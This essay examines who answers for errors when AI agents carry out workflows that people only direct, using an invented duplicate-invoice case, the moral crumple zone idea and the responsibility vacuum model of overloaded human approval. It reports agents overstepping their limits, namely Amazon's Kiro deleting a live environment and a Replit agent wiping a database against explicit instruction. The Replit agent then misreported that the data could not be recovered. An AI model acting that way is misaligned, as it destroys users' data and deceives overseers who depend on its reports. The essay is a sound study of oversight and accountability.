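# Who owns the error when an AI agent carries out a workflow a person only directed

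## Directing, doing and approving: what it means to own an error

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions with tools to reach a goal, without a person choosing each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can break a request into steps and send commands to other software. Companies use agents to pay invoices, change code, handle claims and answer customers. People mostly set the goal and then accept or reject the result, and often the same person does both. When the result is wrong, the person closest to the error usually did not do the work, and it is often unclear who has to answer for it.

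McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), a survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at US enterprises, found that 67 percent used agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17 percent let agents act autonomously. The exact figures in both surveys deserve some caution because they depend on what respondents took "agent" to mean. Still, the gap between 67 and 17 percent suggests that most firms with agents keep a person somewhere in the process.

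There is no agreed definition of an agent. Romain Darous, an engineer at the French data protection authority, notes in *Agentic AI* (2026) that a single OECD report collected around ten. The OECD's summary of that report, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that work over long periods with little supervision. The definitions still have common elements. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and telecoms authority, describes agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence over multiple steps toward a goal that a user defines. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which draws on the technical documents of six developers, adds that human intervention is minimal "once objectives are set". Darous distinguishes agents by their ability to act. A chatbot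 that tells a clerk which invoices are due only supplies information, while a system that sends the payment changes something in the world.

### What changes when an agent takes the steps

A clerk paying an invoice with ordinary accounting software compares it with the purchase order, checks whether the company has already paid, enters the amount and clicks a button. The software does sums and stores records, and it may warn about a repeated invoice number if a programmer wrote a rule for that. But the clerk chooses the steps, so if nobody checked the payment history, the clerk left that step out.

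Darous describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model receives a request, makes a plan, calls a tool (a function in another program, such as "search payments" or "send email"), observes the result and decides what to do next, until the task is done. The person who set the goal may never see the individual steps, and the agent may handle two similar invoices in different ways.

IMDA separates two properties that determine how much this matters. *Action-space* is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. *Autonomy* is how freely it can decide how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure but can send money has a large action-space and little autonomy, while one that can plan freely but only read files has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. Human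 involvement also varies, since a person may approve every action, only significant steps such as payments, or only critical steps or failures, or may watch without approving anything.

Real deployments mix these arrangements. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells business automation, sorted its own IT support tickets by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the last 10 percent, which includes security changes. Who was in charge can therefore differ across the three groups of tickets.

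### An invented example: the duplicate invoice

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its accounts payable. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders, and prepares and sends payments. It handles 400 invoices a day and gets about four of them wrong. A finance manager set the agent's goal, which is to pay every valid invoice on time, and must approve each payment before it goes out. The manager has six hours a day for review, and checking an invoice properly takes three minutes, so the manager can properly check only 120 of the 400. One day a supplier sends the same invoice twice. The agent treats the second copy as new, the manager approves it with the others, and the company pays twice.

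According to PYMNTS's *Wharton Finds 82% of Leaders Use Gen AI Weekly*, 38 percent of enterprise finance chiefs in an earlier survey already used some form of AI in accounts payable, and 43 percent were exploring it.

Besides the manager, three parties were involved in the payment. One is the employee who configured the agent by connecting it to the company's systems, writing its standing instructions and setting its permissions. The other two are companies, which the EU's AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the company that pays the invoices is the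 deployer, and the firm that sold it the agent is the provider. A company that builds its own agent is both. The provider's side may include several firms, since IMDA distinguishes the companies that make the model, the platform, the finished application and the tools.

### Where the error can get in

The duplicate payment could have started at any of seven points, and different people control them.

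| Point | How the duplicate could start there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The instruction stresses paying on time and leaves out duplicates | The manager |
| Permissions | The agent can send payments but cannot read the archive of past ones | The employee who configured it, within limits that senior management sets |
| Data | The supplier appears twice in the company's records, under two names | Staff who maintain the records, and the supplier |
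| Tool use | The agent searches past payments with a mistyped invoice number and finds nothing | The provider, the maker of the search tool and the employee who connected them |
| Execution | The agent carries the false "not yet paid" result into every later step | No person at the time; the provider and deployer beforehand, through testing and built-in stops |
| Review | The screen shows a clean summary and leaves out the search | Whoever designed the screen, and the deployer, which decides how much time the manager gets |
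| Approval | The manager consents to the payment | The manager |

A bad goal is often an incomplete one. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from research on aviation and medicine the idea that a senior person who assumes too much about what a junior knows gives an under-specified request. A human clerk might have asked whether "pay on time" covers a second copy of a bill, but the paper points out that an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because training pushes models to follow instructions and please the user. The plan can also be wrong when the goal is clear, since a model can misread the request or make up a fact. In that case the error didn't start with the manager's instruction, although it may look that way afterward.

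Permissions limit how much damage a mistake can do. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs and, as a rule of thumb, no more authority than the person authorizing it has. But too little access can also cause errors. In the invoice case, an agent that cannot see past payments has no way to recognize a duplicate, however capable the model is.

Errors in data and tool use are hard to spot later because the following steps build on them. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that makes up an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Those orders would be correct if the figure were accurate. Likewise, the duplicate payment goes to the right supplier, in the right amount and on the right day, and is wrong only because the company has already paid.

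Review, which is checking a payment, is easily confused with approval, which is the recorded consent that lets the payment go out. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied the documentation of four AI coding tools. They point out that a stored approval of a software change shows that someone with authority approved it, but not what that person understood. The same is true when a finance manager clicks to approve a payment. IMDA sensibly lists payments among the irreversible actions that should have a human approval step, but a company can follow that advice exactly and still approve every payment with very little review.

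In the table, the manager fully controls only the first and last points. The manager is also the only person named on the payment.

### Accountability, liability and cause

People use "responsible" to mean several things at once in a case like this. The most useful starting point is the definition of accountability that the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

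Suppose the head of finance calls in the manager after the duplicate payment. The manager is the actor and the head of finance is the forum. The manager has to explain what happened, the head of finance can ask why nobody noticed, and the conversation may end in a reprimand or in nothing. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. Without that possibility, he argues, the actor is just providing information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because some consequences are informal, such as bad publicity or a damaged career, and some are positive.

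Under Bovens's definition, publishing information isn't enough for accountability. A company could store every step its agent takes and still not be accountable if nobody has the job of reading the record and asking about it. The forum can be a court, an auditor or a professional body as well as the actor's boss, so one duplicate payment can involve several accountability relationships. The manager answers to the head of finance and the company to its auditor, while the provider may answer to the company, depending on the contract.

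Bovens has people and organizations in mind as actors, and an AI agent does not easily fit that role. It can produce text that reads like an explanation, but it cannot pay a fine or lose a career, and switching it off is closer to repair than to punishment. This creates a difficulty for Tomašev and colleagues' definition of delegation as a set of decisions that includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability to a human or an AI system. A company can transfer authority by giving the agent permission to make payments, but it is much harder to see how accountability could follow. IMDA takes the more conventional view that the organizations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable. That rules out blaming the software but leaves open how accountability is divided between the organization and the human. Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper,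 and that learning machines can open a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly answer for a harm.

*Liability* is a narrower idea, a legal duty to compensate someone or to accept a punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must legally pay misses other useful parts of responsibility, such as answerability. The manager may have to explain the payment at length without owing anyone money, and the company may be liable under a contract for something that no individual in it has to explain.

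*Causal contribution* is also distinct from having to answer for an error. The supplier helped cause the duplicate by sending the invoice twice, but owes the head of finance no justification. The head of finance may have to answer to the board for a payment process that someone else designed. In Olsen's account, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, holding someone to account includes establishing causes, judging conduct and applying sanctions. Farrag and Saber make finer distinctions for software work, asking at each event who had the authority to act, who executed, who had to verify, who bears the consequence and what record remains. When a clerk paid the invoices, the same person often had the authority, executed and verified, but this is rarely so with an agent.

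### The four burdens

Owning an error means having to do one or more of four things: pay for it, explain it, face a sanction for it, or repair it. The error might be a duplicate payment that the company traces to the agent's failed search of past payments.

The deployer pays first because the money left its account. The supplier should return it, but the deployer has to notice the loss and ask. The provider would pay instead if a contract or a court shifted the loss to it. Providers have long tried to avoid this, and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, counted ownership of software without liability for it among four barriers to accountability in computing. The manager or the employee who configured the agent might lose a bonus, but that is a sanction and would cover little of the loss.

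The manager usually has to explain the error first, because their approval is on file, but they know only what the screen showed. The employee who configured the agent can explain its settings and permissions. If anyone can explain why the model mistyped the invoice number, it is the provider, which may have no duty to explain anything to the head of finance. The deployer has to give its auditor a single account that covers all of this.

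All four candidates can be sanctioned, but in different ways. The manager and the employee who configured the agent can be reprimanded or fired. The deployer might receive a critical audit report, and the provider might lose a customer. An employer can discipline its own staff far more easily than it can penalize a vendor, which is one reason to expect what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person takes the blame for a system that person barely controlled.

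The manager's team will probably have to recover the money and correct the books. Someone also has to prevent the error from happening again. The employee who configured the agent can add a rule that blocks any payment matching an earlier one in supplier, amount and date. If the weakness lies in how the model calls tools, only the provider can fix it at the source. Until it does, the deployer can restrict the agent, for instance by letting it prepare payments but not send them, though the company then loses some of the time it bought the agent to save.

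## How blame settles on the nearest person

The manager in the invoice example sets the goal and approves the payment, while other people control most of the steps in between. Still, the head of finance might well treat the duplicate as the manager's mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) drew her idea from accidents with older kinds of automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She allows that this may be deliberate, but her argument doesn't depend on anyone planning it.

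### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Elish, the trouble began at 4 a.m., when two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water in one of the plant's two circuits. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes should have replaced the water, but a worker had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

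The control room also lacked a direct indicator of a key cooling-water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full throughout the accident, so they concluded that the system had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. For more than sixteen hours the reactor did not get enough cooling, and over a third of the core melted.

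Elish accepts that the operators made the accident much worse, but she objects that public attention stopped there. The pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Workers had instructions to test valves in a way that cut corners and saved money. The designers had built a control room that gave the operators wrong information when they needed it. Yet two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it mainly to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

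Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs airspeed readings to work, so it disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computer no longer stops the pilots from stalling it. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down.

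The cockpit made this mistake hard to see. Only one pilot's stick controls the aircraft at a time, and neither stick moves with the other, so at one point a pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. Once the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

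French investigators pointed to a combination of causes, including the crew's training and responses and the feedback the aircraft gave them. US news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish cites a CNN story that did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

I expect most readers to find the second case weaker evidence of misplaced blame than the first, and Elish's own account gives them reason to. She says that the pilots had enough information and time to recover, but adds that the system had prepared them badly, since the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring an Airbus rather than flying it by hand.

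### The Uber crash and what happened afterward

The third case was still open when Elish wrote. On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), but did not correctly classify her or detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an expectation that the Volvo system would have stopped the car in time. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to a single safety driver per car less than five months before the crash, and that the unit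 running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. The prosecutor's office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

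At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defense said that Uber had made a crash a matter of time by putting her in the car without a second employee. Authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone, while her lawyers said she was reading a messaging program that Uber employees used for work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of drivers among the contributing factors.

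The criminal sanction fell on the nearest person, as Elish had feared, but Uber bore the other burdens. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, recounts that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Uber also had to repair the system, and told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Arizona's governor barred the company from further testing in the state.

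### Why the operator is the one left holding it

Many people share control over systems like these. At Three Mile Island they included designers, managers, maintenance workers and regulators, and in Tempe they included the engineers who wrote the software and whoever decided to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Elish observes that formal responsibility does not spread along with control.

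A US federal aviation regulation, for example, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. Its wording has not changed for decades, and courts have consistently upheld it, although autopilots now do most of the flying on a typical commercial trip. The rule's advantage is that everyone knows in advance who is in charge, but it was easier to defend when pilots flew by hand.

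Certification also pushes blame toward the pilot. Under the US guidance that Elish cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. On Flight 447, the frozen sensors were a mechanical fault, and the autopilot disconnected as its certificate required. The disaster came from the interaction between the aircraft and its crew, which no certificate covers. If every certified part has behaved as specified, only the pilot is left as a possible source of failure.

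The phrase "human error" also helps blame settle on the operator, because it nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's. Elish also quotes a 1986 newspaper article about an early Airbus, which promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". On that view, the machine is the better pilot until something goes wrong, and then everyone expects the human to be better. People are bad at suddenly taking over from automation they have only been watching, so they are likely to fall short of this expectation.

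An approval button on an AI agent is much like the autopilot's hand-off. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automated lane change by using the turn signal, which Elish treats as an example of the human keeping all the responsibility. A finance manager who clicks to approve a payment is in a similar position. The provider can point out that its product asks for consent before paying and that the manager gave it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that an organization that requires human review gains both a legal defense and a crumple zone.

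The nearest person doesn't have to be an employee. Google's public accident record for its self-driving cars listed human drivers as at fault in nearly all the collisions, but an unusually high number were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have been driving more cautiously than the people behind them expected. In the invoice case, people could easily blame the supplier, who sent the bill twice.

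### When the pattern does not appear

Elish offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computerized radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, a software fault caused the machine to deliver radiation but display an error suggesting that it hadn't, so the technician delivered another dose. The press did not blame the technicians. A New York Times headline described the problem as a "computer mistake", and patients' lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

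Elish describes several ways the Therac-25 accidents differed from her other cases. They became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators tend to be blamed in the first days after a dramatic event, when reporters have little else to go on. The technicians could also learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong. Finally, the machine plainly failed to do what its makers had designed it to do, while an autopilot that disconnects when it loses its airspeed readings is working as intended.

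Nissenbaum used the same accidents to illustrate how hard it is to identify a responsible person when many programmers and executives each contributed. The technicians escaped blame for the accidents, but it was still unclear which individual at the manufacturer should answer for them.

These conditions give mixed predictions for the duplicate invoice. The manager could not see the failed search, just as the technicians could not see the software fault. But the company will probably look into the payment within days or weeks, the agent sent a correctly formatted payment after getting approval, and the manager's name is on it. Those facts make the manager more likely to be blamed. Much would depend on whether anyone retrieves the search record before the head of finance forms a view.

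Elish says she is analyzing cultural perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, not legal liability. She thinks these perceptions can influence law through press coverage and official reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. These claims are plausible, but her article doesn't test them. She also chose her accidents because they illustrate the concept, so they cannot show how common it is.

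### What people do when asked to assign blame

Another weakness of accident histories as evidence is that no two accidents are alike. An experiment can keep the crash the same and change only who was driving. Edmond Awad and colleagues did this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who could step in. Either could be a human or a machine.

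In some versions the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly took over, so only the secondary driver had made a mistake. Participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. In other versions the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. In these cases, when a human and a machine shared control, participants put less blame on the machine.

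The result with two mistakes supports Elish. It also shows, as her cases can't, that incomplete reporting is not the whole reason people go easy on machines, because the participants were told what each driver had done. The result with one mistake shows a limit to this leniency that fits the Therac-25, since people are willing to blame a machine when no human did anything wrong.

Most disputes about agents at work will resemble the case with two mistakes. An agent prepares a bad payment and a person approves it, just as the software in Tempe failed to brake and the safety driver failed to intervene. I would still be careful about applying the finding to these disputes, because participants were judging a death on the road and were strangers to everyone in the story. A head of finance knows the manager, may have bought the agent, and has a budget to defend, and any of these could shift blame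 toward the manager or toward the agent.

### The Amazon outage

The closest thing to a public test of Elish's idea on an AI agent came in early 2026, when the Financial Times published *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). The story reported that in mid-December engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro change a live system. Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon makes, uses internally and sells. Four people familiar with the matter said that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected a service in parts of mainland China that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing.

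Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In a public rebuttal, Amazon said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called AI's involvement a coincidence.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon agrees that the permissions were wrong, and afterward it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two sides mainly dispute whether "user error" is a fair name for what happened.

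I don't think "user error" is an adequate label, at least not by itself. Amazon has not said who misconfigured the role. If the engineer did, the label fits reasonably well. If another team did, or if the role followed a company default, someone other than the person using the agent made the error. The engineer presumably didn't choose to let agents inherit an engineer's full permissions, and Amazon's fix was to change company procedure.

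Amazon's claim about other tools is true about permissions, since a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment. But it doesn't cover how likely an experienced engineer would be to do that to fix a fault, which is what matters for deciding whether the agent contributed. Amazon did say it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A senior employee of the cloud division called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The company was also pressing its staff to use these tools, with a target for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

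Amazon's reaction closely matches Elish's description, because the company cleared its product and blamed a person. The public reaction does not match it, since headlines such as Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* presented the agent as the cause and Amazon's explanation as the news. In Elish's cases, reporters mostly followed the official account of the operators. One likely reason for the difference is that Amazon employees gave reporters a competing account. It also matters that nobody was hurt and that neither Amazon nor the Financial Times named an engineer for the public to be angry with.

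Medsker and Virmani read the outage as a textbook crumple zone in which the engineer "absorbed liability" for something the engineer could not interrupt. But neither the Financial Times nor Amazon mentioned any discipline, so the public record doesn't show whether the engineer suffered any consequences. Medsker and Virmani also overstate the case when they write that no human could have prevented the failure. Perhaps nobody could have stopped the deletion once it began, but narrower permissions or a second approval could have prevented it, and their own article notes that Amazon's two-person rule did not extend to agents.

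A second dispute followed within weeks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again used the phrase "user error", but this time it added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

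That is a longer chain than the label implies. Somebody let the wiki go out of date, somebody connected the AI tool to it, the tool turned it into advice, and an engineer acted on the advice. The word "user" describes only the engineer, who came last. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting that was to discuss it. Whoever removed it might have been correcting a mistake or trying to protect the tools, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

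### The corrections nobody counts

Elish looks at what happens after a failure. Medsker and Virmani think this leaves out half of the operator's role. In their view, the person in the crumple zone also makes the unnoticed corrections that prevent most failures, and the organization credits the AI for that reliability. They connect this to research on "ghost work", the hidden human labor behind systems that look automatic, and to the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea that institutions can wrong people by refusing to treat them as knowing anything. They argue that when a worker flags an error, the organization treats it as training data rather than as a professional judgment.

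In the invoice example, suppose the manager catches every error in the 120 invoices a day that get a proper check. If the agent's four daily errors are spread evenly across all 400 invoices, the manager catches a little over one and a little under three get through. Anyone who counts only the bad payments that went out will put the agent's error rate at about 0.7 percent, when it is 1 percent. The manager's checks make the agent look more accurate, which someone could use to argue for giving the manager less time to review. The head of finance hears about the manager only when a duplicate gets through.

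Medsker and Virmani give no new data for this, and the ghost-work research mostly concerns data labelers and content moderators, whose position differs from that of a salaried approver. Some support comes from a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, which Nolan reports. Nearly 30 percent of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. That suggests experienced staff do a lot of correction, but it doesn't show whether their employers notice.

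### When the operator really is at fault

Elish's idea can be misused to excuse carelessness. Some people who use a machine that fails are careless, so not everyone near the failure is a crumple zone.

Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when the agent began deleting the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev had made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, so the agent could not tell the real system from the duplicates it was supposed to clean up. He got the data back with help from Amazon's cloud support. Grigorev blamed himself, writing afterward that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it carry out the changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

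Claude Code has settings that make it ask before it acts, and Grigorev chose how closely to supervise it. He also set the goal and configured the agent, and the data at risk was his own. Someone might still criticize the product for making the risky option convenient. But limited control is part of the definition of a moral crumple zone, and he had a good deal of it.

In a contrasting case from 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit and had explicitly told it not to touch live data. Medsker and Virmani recount that the agent still wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then produced a false statement that he could not recover them. Lemkin had set the right limit, but the platform did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive later announced changes, including automatic separation of test and live systems. It would be strange to call the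 deletion user error, although Lemkin was the nearest person and had chosen to use the agent.

Most cases will fall somewhere between these two, and Vasquez's probably does. If she was watching television, she neglected the one task Uber had given her. But Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and left one person alone to watch software that rarely required intervention. The NTSB listed both her conduct and Uber's among the causes, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

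## Whether an approver can check what the agent did

Blaming the finance manager for the duplicate payment makes sense only if a careful person in that job could have caught it. The manager has time to check 120 of the 400 invoices the agent handles each day, but has to approve all 400. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) base a general argument about human approval on this kind of mismatch. They write mainly about software teams, where agents propose code changes and a person approves each one, but they also apply the argument to payments.

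### Authority and capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish two things that people usually expect an approver to have. *Authority* is the formal right to make a decision take effect, which a person can have without understanding the decision at all. *Capacity* is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what the agent did with it and how it could go wrong, well enough to answer for it. Capacity requires time, attention and access to the underlying material, which for an invoice means the bill, the order and the payment history. An experienced accountant who can approve an invoice but can see only a summary of it has authority without capacity.

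They define a *responsibility vacuum* for a decision D as follows, where E stands for any person or body involved:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A vacuum exists when a decision took effect and nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to examine it properly. The manager's failure to understand a payment therefore does not create a vacuum if a colleague who could also release payments was able to examine it. In the invoice example there was no such colleague. The manager had authority but saw only a clean summary. The employee who configured the agent could have read the failed search but had no right to approve payments.

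The name is broader than the definition, which covers only single decisions, so the company can still owe money for the duplicate, and the head of finance can still have to explain why one person was approving 400 payments a day. Romanchuk and Bondar also assume that people are responsible only for decisions they can understand. Many would reject that, since courts routinely hold adults to contracts they signed without reading.

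### Fifty-four seconds per invoice

The model compares G, the number of decisions needing approval that agents generate in a given period, with H, the number that the approver can meaningfully verify in the same period. In the example, G is 400 a day and H is 120, so G/H is about 3.3. The manager could check 120 invoices fully and approve the other 280 unread, or spread six hours evenly over all 400, which leaves 54 seconds for an invoice that needs 180.

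| Invoices per day (G) | G/H | Time for each if the manager looks at all of them | Reviewers needed to check all of them properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 216 seconds | 1 |
| 120 | 1 | 180 seconds | 1 |
| 400 | 3.3 | 54 seconds | 4 |
| 4,000 | 33 | 5.4 seconds | 34 |

Romanchuk and Bondar think approval works as intended as long as the rate at which agents produce decisions (G) is no higher than the rate at which people can check them (H). Once G exceeds H by some factor τ (tau), they claim, checking stops working altogether. The approver has less time for each decision than anyone needs to understand it, and so relies on stand-ins such as a green tick. In this *ritual review*, as they call it, the approver still approves or rejects, but the choice no longer depends on understanding. The stored approval looks the same whether or not the approver understood the decision.

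Hiring more reviewers works at 400 invoices a day, because four people could check them all. But Romanchuk and Bondar argue that checking grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers, whereas a company can multiply an agent's output by running more copies. At 4,000 invoices a day, the company would need 34 reviewers, and it would probably not have bought the agent on those terms. Still, a company reaches that point by choosing volume over checking. Romanchuk and Bondar assume pressure for throughput. They also assume that a person must approve each decision separately and that nobody is responsible for a whole batch, and an organization could change both.

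Romanchuk and Bondar's paper makes its argument without data, as Farrag and Saber also point out, and its code examples are schematic. Nobody has calibrated the threshold τ, so a company can't use the model to judge whether a ratio of 3.3 is tolerable. Romanchuk and Bondar say they don't need a value for τ, because for any fixed H some G is large enough to cross it. But that assumes a threshold exists, and a skeptic could reasonably expect review to get steadily worse as G grows, without one. With 54 seconds, a manager might still compare the supplier, amount and date with recent payments and catch an obvious duplicate.

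### Why more automated tests might mean shallower review

Software companies often respond to failures by adding automated tests to continuous integration (CI), the system that checks each proposed code change and reports whether it passed. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding checks can make human review shallower. Each new check gives reviewers another sign that the change is sound, and reading a sign takes much less time than reading the code, so reviewers short of time read more signs and less code. Eventually they no longer routinely open the code, which lowers H even if their hours stay the same.

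In accounts payable, the equivalent would be a row of ticks beside each invoice for a known supplier, a matching order and a correct amount. The duplicate invoice could have all three. It could even have a tick for "not yet paid" if that tick came from the agent's own failed search for an earlier payment. Romanchuk and Bondar warn about this design, in which a system accepts an agent's report of success as if it were an independent check.

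Their claim is about who understands a decision, but a company may care more about how many errors get through. Suppose new automated checks stop three of the agent's four daily errors, and the manager stops opening invoices as a result. One bad payment a day goes out, compared with almost three when the manager checked 120 invoices by hand. The company loses less money, but nobody there understood the payment that went wrong.

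In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete short tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks missed. Participants resolved only 28 of 71 of these defects, although the instructions had warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The experiment had no version without automated checks, so it is unclear whether people would have looked harder without them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, however, Dhanorkar (2026) found developers who treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

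AI reviewers are a newer kind of automated check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200 percent in a year, and that customers said many changes got "skims rather than deep reads". If reviewing hours stayed the same, the amount of code per hour of reviewing tripled. After Anthropic added an AI reviewer, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The AI writes comments itself, so the rise doesn't show that people were reading more closely.

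Automated review comments can also take up attention. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone has to accept. Projects accepted 45 percent of the requests reviewed only by AI tools and 68 percent of those reviewed only by humans. Among 98 rejected or abandoned requests with AI-only review, 60 percent had received feedback that was mostly noise. Projects may send different kinds of changes to human reviewers, so the gap in acceptance may not be due entirely to the reviewer.

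### How people review agents' work

Human review is still the main safeguard in many places. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that 72 percent of managers and more senior staff in the latest Wharton and GBK survey had shifted their focus from creating outputs to managing what AI produces.

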